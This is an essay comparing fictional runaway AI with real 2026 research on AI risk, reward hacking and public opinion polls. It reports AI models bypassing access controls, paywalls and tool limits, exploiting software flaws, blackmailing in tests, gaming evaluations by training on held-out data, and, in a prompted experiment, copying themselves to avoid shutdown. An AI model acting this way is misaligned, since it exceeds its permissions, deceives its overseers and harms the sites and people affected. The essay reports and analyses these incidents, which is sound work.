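A malicious AI gives the audience somebody to hate. In 2015, a teacher asked Stephen Hawking online about what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation" with students. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence" (reprinted in Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He compared people to ants. Somebody in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants. ATHENA in *Rule 34* fits this description because it kills spammers only to stop spam, whereas PAL is angry at being thrown away.

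Hawking's answers still leave Skynet partly plausible. In another answer, he said that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, the same instrumental goals that ELOPe pursues. Skynet attacks when people try to switch it off, which is consistent with such a drive. It is less believable that the danger begins when Skynet becomes self-aware, as if consciousness came with hostility.

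Rojas (2026) argues in *Forget Skynet* that HAL 9000 is a more useful warning than Skynet. HAL must give the astronauts accurate information and hide the purpose of their mission from them, and it kills them when it cannot do both. Rojas compares this with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. Some of the models had been set tasks they apparently could not complete, and the more persistent ones took increasing risks. The incident looks more like HAL's problem than Skynet's hatred, though HAL too has the calm voice and red eye of a film villain.

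A single culprit shows the audience where the danger is. The Entity can enter almost any computer, yet defeating it requires its original source code, which is aboard the sunken submarine. Hunt dives for the code, and his team traps the Entity on one small storage device. Real software that had copied itself widely would not need to keep an original that could harm it. A single culprit also simplifies the human side of the story. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a committee, a rival company and two governments all contribute to the loss of control, and no single person could fix it by removing a drive.

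The first two changes make the fight winnable, because a hero can beat an enemy with bad intentions and one weak point. Writers therefore have to give a superhuman machine at least one stupid weakness. PAL can coordinate millions of robots, but they malfunction when they see a pug. Skynet has a time machine but usually sends only one assassin at a time. Some well-known films are exceptions. Colossus wins, *Terminator 3* ends in nuclear war, and nobody fights in *Her*. Even so, a series needs survivors to continue, and John Connor lives to lead the resistance.

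None of this proves that people worry too much. Bostrom thought that correcting for good-story bias might mean giving more weight to dull disasters, which might raise the estimate of total risk. Someone who has learned from films to expect robots in the street may be too afraid of robots and not afraid enough of a program like ELOPe, which takes over by getting managers to approve things.

### Do the films mislead or warn?

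AI researchers were objecting to Skynet before AI could hold a conversation. BBC News' *Why Terminator*, published in October 2019 when *Terminator: Dark Fate* was released, collected objections from several of them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said the films paint a picture "not coherent with the current understanding of how AI systems are built". He added that superintelligent AI was very far away, and that the best systems of the day could not control the body of a mouse. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen" because progress still came in narrow skills. Bengio wanted people to worry more about what humans would do with AI, including surveillance, warfare and growing inequality.

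Some of the researchers blamed journalists as well as film-makers. News outlets had illustrated fairly small advances with pictures of the Terminator, and Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, suggested using photographs of the developers' office cubicles instead. The BBC's reporter agreed but asked whether readers would have clicked on an article without a killer robot. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same complaint in 2023 about early coverage of his company, although he admitted that the greatest science fiction he knew was about AIs going rogue. Reason's *The Terminator*, a 2024 review that quotes him, concludes that killer robots make people "more freaked out" than they should be.

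Part of the 2019 case is now weaker. Grefenstette's argument depended on AI staying narrow, and today's general-purpose models write software, solve research problems and operate computers. Bengio has also changed his mind about the danger. In an October 2025 interview that Fortune republished in May 2026, he warned that the race between companies could bring humanity closer to extinction by creating machines with "preservation goals". The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that he thinks the threat could arrive within a decade, from systems that learn such goals from human language and behaviour. A machine that protects itself from people is the central idea of *The Terminator*. Bengio's first objection still holds, because training a language model does not involve connecting a computer to missiles and waiting for it to become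 self-aware.

"I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen," Cameron said in 2023. A more careful defence of such films is that they can be right about people's reliance on machines even if they are wrong about the machines. Mekado Murphy, a film journalist, argued in the *New York Times* in 2020 that they can usefully warn of the problems of depending too much on technology. Two of the BBC's critics also saw some value in *Dark Fate*. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said it might make people think about future wars, and Bryson thought it was good to get them thinking about autonomous weapons.

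The best evidence for this defence is the scene in which Brewster activates Skynet. He has no reason to trust it with the country's defences, but the networks are failing, his superior wants an answer, and he has nothing else to offer. The technician in *A Logic Named Joe* is in much the same position when he refuses to shut down the tank. Neither man's decision depends on how the machine became intelligent, so a viewer could learn from Brewster's mistake without believing the film's account of how Skynet works.

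## Could ordinary software set off an intelligence explosion?

Telephone networks and computer worms have been around for decades, and none has become a mind. Fiction's runaway optimisers have closer real counterparts. AI systems sometimes pursue a task by methods nobody wanted, and companies now build such systems into everyday products. Whether one could also make itself rapidly more intelligent depends mostly on how well AI can do AI research.

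### Size, connection and copying

Clarke's telephone network and Heinlein's Mike become conscious once they have enough switches, which for Mike is about fifteen billion. The main chip in an expensive modern phone has more transistors than that, each of which is a switch. The internet connects billions of phones and other computers, yet nobody has found any sign that the internet as a whole understands or wants anything.

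The switches in a telephone exchange connect one caller to another, and the exchange learns nothing from the calls, however many switches it has. Today's AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text and the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, a process repeated an enormous number of times. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful assistant. All this takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so a telephone company could not train such a system by accident.

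The awakening plot is realistic in one respect, which is that engineers can be surprised by what their software can do. They choose a model's size and training data, but they do not write its abilities one by one, and they discover some of them only by testing the finished model. Vinge's researchers, who protest that they were only tweaking some parameters, are believable to that extent. Overall ability is more predictable. Kaplan notes that researchers can use a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, to forecast how strong it will be after the first stage of training.

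Some academics also expect the danger to begin when a machine becomes conscious. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or comparable harm. Many of the papers linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a similar mental state. One predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues object that such states are hard to observe from outside, unlike the results of a game between a person and a machine.

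Worms can spread quickly without becoming more intelligent. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was 376 bytes long, and in its first minute the number of infected computers doubled about every eight and a half seconds. Within ten minutes it had reached most of the roughly 75,000 machines it could infect, but every copy was identical to the first. P-1, in Ryan's novel, improves as it spreads because each copy learns from its attempts to break in and passes on what it has learned.

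A worm built around a modern AI model could adapt in a similar way, but the most capable models are far too large to run on an ordinary office computer. Copying a program does not give it new abilities, so ten thousand copies of the Slammer worm are no more able to do research than one. But if a single copy of an AI could already do competent research, ten thousand copies would make a large research department.

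### Getting round restrictions

Runaway optimisation happens on a small scale whenever an AI system gets a high score in a way the task does not allow. Researchers call this reward hacking. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) looked for it while testing how well AI systems plan experiments. They report in *TasteVal* that the most common violation was training on the data set aside for checking progress, much as a pupil might memorise the answers to a practice exam. This accounted for a third of the invalid entries. The newest models broke no rules in their final entries, which Jaffe and Sherburn attribute partly to careful instructions and task design. Developers can therefore reduce reward hacking, at least when they can guess which shortcuts a model might find.

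Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has tested leading models in invented scenarios with more at stake, where they resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage. It has since reported much less of this behaviour in the blackmail tests, but its later case studies include agents that alter records, hide a change to a program or steer a human co-worker. ELOPe does much the same when it rewrites Avogadro's staff emails.

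Claude has also taken unwanted actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
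- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for reading web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases had minimal impact. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

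In these cases, as in *Avogadro Corp*, a program with a task meets a restriction and finds a way past it. An employee would normally understand that a fee or a locked page means they should stop and ask. But ELOPe also uses each success to prepare the next one, while in Anthropic's account Claude did not use its access to take over other systems or improve itself.

Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the incidents during its cybersecurity exercises, which it had described in July and September. Even in those incidents, the models kept to their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide the evidence. In some cases, the models tried to stop the task. Claude Mythos 5's narrow task limited what it attempted but did not make it careful. When researchers later altered one transcript to include stronger signs that the situation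 was real, the model acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but still attacked.

### Does it need a will to survive?

ELOPe also fights every attempt to switch it off, and people disagree much more about whether real AI would do that. Science writer Amanda Gefter argues in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) that today's systems show no evidence of a will to survive. She checked the transcripts behind two widely told stories and found that people had prompted most of the alarming behaviour.

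In the first story, as the historian Yuval Noah Harari tells it, GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle that a website used to keep out bots, so it hired a person through the odd-job service TaskRabbit and claimed to have poor eyesight. According to Gefter, the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire somebody, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and reminded it what to do when it lost track. GPT-4 did make up the excuse about its eyesight, but Gefter thinks this was a likely thing to write because the internet is full of accounts of people with poor sight struggling with such puzzles.

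The second story comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He told an audience in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it did not want to be shut down. The transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, show that people had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it an email explaining that the company no longer shared that goal and therefore planned to replace the chatbot.

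Hinton defended his view to Gefter by again using the argument about instrumental goals, saying that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will realise that it has to survive in order to do what people ask. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Gefter that people do not behave like this. Someone sent for a cup of coffee does not try to collect the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had used the same errand in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) to reach the opposite conclusion, since a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

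The person fetching coffee has many other concerns and knows that the coffee is not very important. A program with a single goal and no idea of how much success is enough lacks this restraint. Hinton and Mitchell therefore disagree partly about whether a trained model is more like the person or the program. The October cases do not settle this question, because Claude went further than a considerate employee would but not nearly as far as ELOPe.

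Gefter's account of the chatbot experiment also makes it more like *Avogadro Corp*, where David Ryan, too, tells a program to put one goal above everything else. Gefter concludes that people have no reason to fear that AI will deceive them to avoid being shut down, "Unless, of course, we tell them to." In the novel, a tired programmer more or less tells the program to, and no colleague checks his work. Gefter has a good case against the idea that the chatbot developed a survival instinct by itself, but her exception covers the kind of accident Hertling describes.

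Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, has a deeper objection. He belongs to a school of thought that traces all caring back to how living things keep themselves alive. A cell must take in matter and energy while keeping itself separate from its surroundings, or it falls apart. A language model remains the same whatever it writes, so nothing is at stake for it. On this view, a machine cannot arrive at survival as a subgoal of something else. It would have to care about survival first, and it would then be a poor servant. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they wanted an autonomous robot, because it might refuse a trip to Mars as too risky.

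Di Paolo's argument makes it less likely that ELOPe would feel threatened, but it does not rule out self-protective behaviour, since a chess program protects its king without caring about anything. Mitchell herself warned Gefter that AI systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

### Everyday products with AI inside

When Hertling and Stross published their novels in 2011, a spam filter sorted messages and could do almost nothing else. To make it order goods or write to customers, its makers had to program each ability. Today, a company that sells an email or travel-booking tool can connect it to a general AI model, usually one trained by another company. The tool can then read messages, write replies, fill in forms and buy things through the user's accounts. The model may also give the tool abilities that the seller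 never asked for, such as writing software or finding flaws in websites.

The line between ordinary software and AI has therefore blurred. Nobody designs a booking tool to be a powerful mind, but somebody deliberately trained the model inside it. Any accident would come from combining that model with a careless instruction and too much access. Users often give an AI agent the passwords it needs. Agents can also interact with one another, as they do on Moltbook, a social network made for them, and a network of trained models starts with more capabilities than a network of telephone switches.

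People who doubt the stories about rogue AI can accept much of this. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society, including the infrastructure it runs on and the power of the companies that own it. *Avogadro Corp* supports them, since ELOPe is dangerous mainly because of what the company's mail system lets it do.

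Even so, a booking tool that misuses an account is not close to causing an intelligence explosion. The model usually runs on its maker's servers, and the tool only exchanges text with it. Getting round a website's fee doesn't change the numbers that determine the model's abilities. To make itself more intelligent, the tool would have to be good at research and gain control of the model and enough chips to train it.

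### The growth equation

Good left open how quickly an intelligence explosion would go, and a simple equation shows what the speed depends on. Let *I* stand for the system's intelligence and *t* for time in years. Then

dI/dt = c·I^p.

The left-hand side is the rate at which intelligence increases. The number *c* sets the general pace, and *p* describes how strongly the system's current intelligence affects that rate. Suppose the system starts at a level of 1 and *c* is 0.1 a year. The three versions below start at the same speed and differ only in *p*.

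| Value of p | Level after ten years | Time to reach 2 | Further time to reach 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | Grows without limit as the tenth year ends | 5 years | 2.5 years |

When *p* is below 1, the system keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When *p* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, as with money earning a fixed rate of interest. When *p* is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and only this case deserves to be called an explosion. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the equation would stop applying at some point, perhaps because the system had run out of chips or electricity. The value of *c* also matters. If *c* were 1 instead of 0.1, the case with *p* = 2 would take one year instead of ten. A story in which the explosion happens overnight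 needs high values of both *p* and *c*.

Most ordinary software has no feedback loop in which each improvement helps produce the next. Engineers write each new version of a spam filter, and a better filter doesn't help them write the next one faster. ELOPe does have such a loop, because more servers make it more persuasive, which can get it more servers.

A more intelligent system does better research, which raises *p*. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further step may take more work, which lowers *p*. Many experiments also take a fixed amount of computing time, however clever the person or program that designed them.

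Nobody knows the value of *p* because nobody has yet seen an AI system improve itself without help through several doublings. Past progress gives only indirect evidence, since people did most of the research and the supply of chips was growing at the same time. Intelligence also has no natural unit. A system whose score doubles every year on one scale may gain a steady ten points a year on another, so forecasts based on the two scales would be quite different.

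### How much AI research can AI do?

AI already does a large part of the engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a standard test in which AI systems try to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The testing organisation METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its existing tests could measure. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure. Fully recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without people, has not happened yet.

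Research also requires judgement about which problems to tackle, which experiments to run and what to make of the results. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the last two separately from programming skill. In their test, a person or an AI model plays the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate AI system writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The researcher keeps planning new experiments until they have used 40 hours on a single powerful chip. A typical problem is to choose the best 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of about five billion, for training a small language model in nine languages.

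Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and used the best attempt on each task as the standard. If the expert reaches a certain score after 20 hours of computing and a model reaches it after 10, the model counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from about every fourteen months before that.

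This looks like the start of an acceleration, but another measure in the same study does not. Judged by final score rather than speed, the models have improved at the same pace since 2023, with a doubling every 14.6 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed a clear target by hiding the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored gains smaller than that, while one of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

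None of the 540 model entries that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea. Most combined or adjusted known methods. The human experts produced no inventions on these tasks either, so the result doesn't prove that people still have something AI lacks. The limit of forty hours on one chip may have left little room for invention.

The test also doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on. In another test, TASTE, Anthropic asked human researchers and AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The humans agreed with the experts' verdicts 77 per cent of the time and the models 60 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models were good at predicting the broad direction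 of a field but much worse at predicting concrete approaches. This comparison measures how closely the proposals resemble human researchers' work, so a good idea that nobody had thought of would also score badly.

### Better methods or more chips?

A program that escaped into the internet would find it much easier to improve its own software than to build chip factories. How far it could get would depend on whether better methods are enough without more chips. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, training a model of the same ability takes about a sixth as much computing power each year as it did the year before. Kaplan writes that most of the recent growth in what models can do has come from better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated.

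But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that progress in algorithms follows from spending on computing power. This assumption rules out an explosion through software alone. If it is correct, a program hiding on a few thousand stolen chips would improve more slowly than the company it had escaped from.

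Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into two existing models of AI progress. One, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, covers when AI research could keep itself going without more human effort, which is close to the question of whether *p* reaches 1. In a fully automated laboratory, the loop sustains itself if the effect of better researchers on the speed of progress is above about 0.21, and Cunningham's group estimates this effect at between 0.15 and 0.3. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, only values in the upper half of that range are high enough, and even those are too low once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

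The other model comes from the group behind *AI 2027*. Replacing its original figure with Jaffe and Sherburn's raises the chance that better research judgement alone would make each doubling faster than the last from 51 to 88 per cent, and moves the median date for superintelligence from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn describe these results as naive extrapolations. The results depend on the assumptions that progress measured on one chip, with quick and reliable scoring, carries over to the largest laboratories, and that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the skills they tested.

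In the papers they reviewed, Bareis and colleagues found bold and often unsupported claims, including growth models that predict runaway progress and speculative estimates of when it will become catastrophic. They add that such futures cannot be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They gathered the papers in September 2024, so the review does not cover the measurements of 2026, and researchers no longer rely on analogy alone. But a forecast that moves by more than a year when one number changes is still very uncertain, and the critics are right to object when people present such dates as findings.

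### The coding assistant

If an explosion did begin with everyday software, a coding assistant at an AI company would be a more likely source than an email tool, because some of the programs the assistant writes train the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. Anthropic has started to publish figures on how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides up its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

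A secret directive like Ryan's would do far more damage in this setting, because the program receiving it would be helping to build its own successor. It could pass on a faulty goal without taking over any outside computers. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because it is uncertain whether AI systems share their makers' aims. An explosion that began this way would be only partly unplanned, since the company would have wanted faster research but misjudged how fast it would become.

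## Which fears do the stories express, and does the public share them?

The people who write these stories are not typical of the public, since many have worked as programmers or AI researchers. William Hertling was answering a friend's challenge and Gwern Branwen wanted to stretch readers' imaginations; neither was trying to record what the public fears. The stories are good evidence only of what worries or interests people like the writers.

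Software that works as intended also makes a poor plot, so writers would choose runaway machines even if nobody found them frightening. Readers enjoy stories about plenty of dangers they don't expect to meet, as the popularity of zombie films shows. Several of the machine minds, including Webmind, are friendly, and treating ATHENA's murders in *Rule 34* as a sign of public dread would mean treating these characters as a sign of public hope.

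Better evidence has to come from people who didn't write the stories. If a fear is common, people should report it when pollsters ask about it specifically, since a general dislike of AI could have other causes, such as the electricity it uses. Some people should also mention the fear unprompted, and it should be more common in the places and years where people live with the conditions the story describes. Sales are weaker evidence. *Avogadro Corp* sold about 50,000 copies in ten years, or about one for every 6,700 Americans.

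### What the British thought in 2019

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) came unusually close to asking the public about stories. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, Cambridge researchers, had earlier sorted English-language stories about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will keep them alive (immortality), but fear becoming more machine than human (inhumanity). They want freedom from work (ease), but not to lose their jobs (obsolescence). They want a machine that satisfies their desires (gratification), but might come to prefer it to other people (alienation). They also want AI to give them power over their enemies (dominance), but the AI may turn on them (uprising).

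The survey presented each hope and fear as a short claim about what AI might do. A market research firm put the claims to an online panel on behalf of the BBC, and weighted the 1,078 responses to match the British population. Only the 85 per cent of respondents who said they had heard of AI rated their feelings about each claim, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). Cave and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement, and measured likelihood in the same way.

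| Narrative | What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
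| Gratification | Become the perfect friend, who always listens | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the country's armed forces with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

The last claim is the closest to an intelligence explosion. It was the third best known, and while 16 per cent of people thought it unlikely, nearly twice as many thought it likely. But respondents read only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", not whether anyone intended this, so a person who agreed might have been thinking of Colossus, ELOPe or a strong chess program.

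Before showing people the claims, the researchers asked them how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 per cent described computers doing something like thinking, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Nearly 8 per cent expressed anxiety, including 36 people who wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". One feared that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". Fourteen people mentioned fiction, including six who named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two who named *The Terminator*. They named only films and television series, none of which was about ordinary software.

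Respondents also felt powerless, and 61.8 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought they were too old for anyone to listen to them, and others thought technology would advance no matter what anybody did. Many blamed institutions. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?", and another expected that "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks". Most people in the stories are in the same position, since nobody consults them about ELOPe or Skynet.

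The survey has some weaknesses. The claim about obsolescence covered relationships as well as jobs, so it overlapped with the one about alienation, as Cave and colleagues acknowledge. The survey also measured British opinion before ChatGPT, when few people had had a conversation with an AI.

### Unease in 2026

People have since become more worried, at least in the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent American surveys, all using random samples. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited. When Pew first asked in 2021, with slightly different wording, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one.

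The answers a poll offers make a large difference to its results. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose. Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34 per cent said more good, almost four times the share who told Pew they were excited. But negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3 per cent when it asked a random sample the same question.

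Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In late September, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Democrats were more likely to say too fast (76 per cent) than Republicans (54 per cent). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 per cent, although Pew's respondents could also say they weren't sure. In September, Ipsos (2026) reported record levels of anxiety about technology in Britain.

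These figures don't show which fears cause the unease. Five fears recur in the stories, and pollsters have asked about some of them much more directly than others.

### Dependence on systems that nobody can switch off

In Hertling's *A.I. Apocalypse*, people can switch off the warring programs, but only by shutting down the internet that everyone relies on. The technicians in *A Logic Named Joe* face much the same problem with shutting down the tank.

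No pollster seems to have asked people whether they fear that ordinary software will become superintelligent by accident. The nearest questions are about human control of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few people would call human control unimportant, and the answers don't show whether respondents think humans are losing it.

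Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one American in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or who gets a medical procedure first. Around half would not use it for these decisions at all. Yet 72 per cent have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024, and 27 per cent use AI every day.

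People therefore object to handing over decisions, but dependence in the stories rarely begins that way. Leinster's tank became indispensable gradually, as people used their logics for everyday chores. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, describes real adoption similarly, saying that people take up AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". The figures show that reliance is growing, as it does in the fiction, but not that many people are afraid of being unable to give it up.

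### Harm that nobody decided on

The researcher in Branwen's story ends the world by running a routine experiment. Neither he nor the company that employed him wanted to hurt anyone.

Many people worry about harm that no human ordered. In the September poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll that month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had to choose between two dangers, and 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The results are compatible because a person can fear both and still think criminals and governments are the greater threat.

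*Avogadro Corp* would be hard to place in either of Quinnipiac's categories, because ELOPe acts autonomously but is carrying out an instruction from David Ryan, who only wants to save his project. Pollsters have mostly asked about malicious people and dangerous machines, not careless instructions. People who worry about a mistake like Ryan's have to choose the nearer answer, and they probably won't all choose the same one. The 33 per cent could also include many who imagine a hostile machine like Skynet. So the polls show a widespread fear of AI acting by itself, but they don't show how many people think of this as an accident.

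### Manipulation by one's own tools

The clearest scene of this kind is ELOPe's pilot test, in which it persuades even its own developers. Its skill at persuasion later becomes dangerous because people already trust it to write for them.

No major poll appears to have asked whether people expect their own software to manipulate them, but polls do cover the related subject of misinformation. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from March 2026, 84 per cent of Americans were concerned about the effect of technology on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effect on privacy. Misinformation usually comes from strangers, though, so a person may be very suspicious of fake videos and still accept whatever their own assistant suggests, much as Avogadro's managers accept emails that seem to come from colleagues.

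The reaction to the "perfect friend" in the 2019 survey may hint at a fear of manipulation. Cave and colleagues had written this claim as a hope and were surprised that nearly three times as many people felt concerned as felt excited. Some of those respondents may have suspected a friend who was too eager to please, as Hanna's players in *Friendship Is Optimal* should have suspected CelestAI. But the written answers suggest a different worry, that machines will replace human company. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old whom the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, shared this worry, saying that AI "can create a lack of personal connections". Of the five fears, manipulation by one's own tools has the weakest support in the surveys, although the best-known novel about an ordinary product depends on it.

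### Companies that deploy what they do not understand

The hedge fund in *The Fear Index* fires its chief risk officer when he objects to VIXAL's trades. The fund keeps VIXAL running even though nobody there can explain what it is doing.

The evidence that the public shares this fear is much stronger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29 per cent had not much, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Eighty-six per cent would require the companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were against. This question is better than most because it mentions a drawback, and people can easily support safety when they think it has none.

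Many people doubt that politicians will control AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent said they trusted neither main party to handle it well. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare her lessons, complained to the Associated Press that the government lets the companies "do whatever they want". In 2019, a British respondent called governments "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

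It is less clear whether people think the companies don't understand their products, or think they understand them well but put profit first. Both kinds of failure appear in the stories. Galvanic's engineers sincerely believe that Sable is safe, while Hoffmann's partner lets VIXAL keep trading after it has nearly killed Hoffmann. Quinnipiac's question about trust doesn't separate incompetence from greed, so we can't tell how many of the 74 per cent had each in mind.

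### Being overpowered or displaced

After Sable's plague, robots do the work of the people who died. This combines the fear that AI will overpower people with the fear that it will take their jobs. Polls usually treat these two fears separately.

For the first, the most quoted recent figure is Quinnipiac's 73 per cent. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is fair if the risk can be small, because a person may be somewhat concerned about something they think has a one per cent chance of happening.

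Questions worded differently get very different results. The table compares Quinnipiac's question with YouGov's March survey and questions from three other sources: The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

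| Source and month in 2026 | What people assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Express Tribune, September | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds said at least moderate |
| YouGov, September | Concern that AI will cause the end of humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
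| YouGov, March | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, May to June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said likely |

AI is a technology, so anyone concerned that AI will end humanity should also be concerned that a technology will. The figure for technology in general may be lower because that question had firmer wording ("will cause" instead of "could potentially threaten"). Naming AI also gives people something definite to picture, as the invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. The lowest figure comes from the only question in the table about whether extinction is likely. Even by that figure, more than a quarter of American voters expect AI to wipe out humanity.

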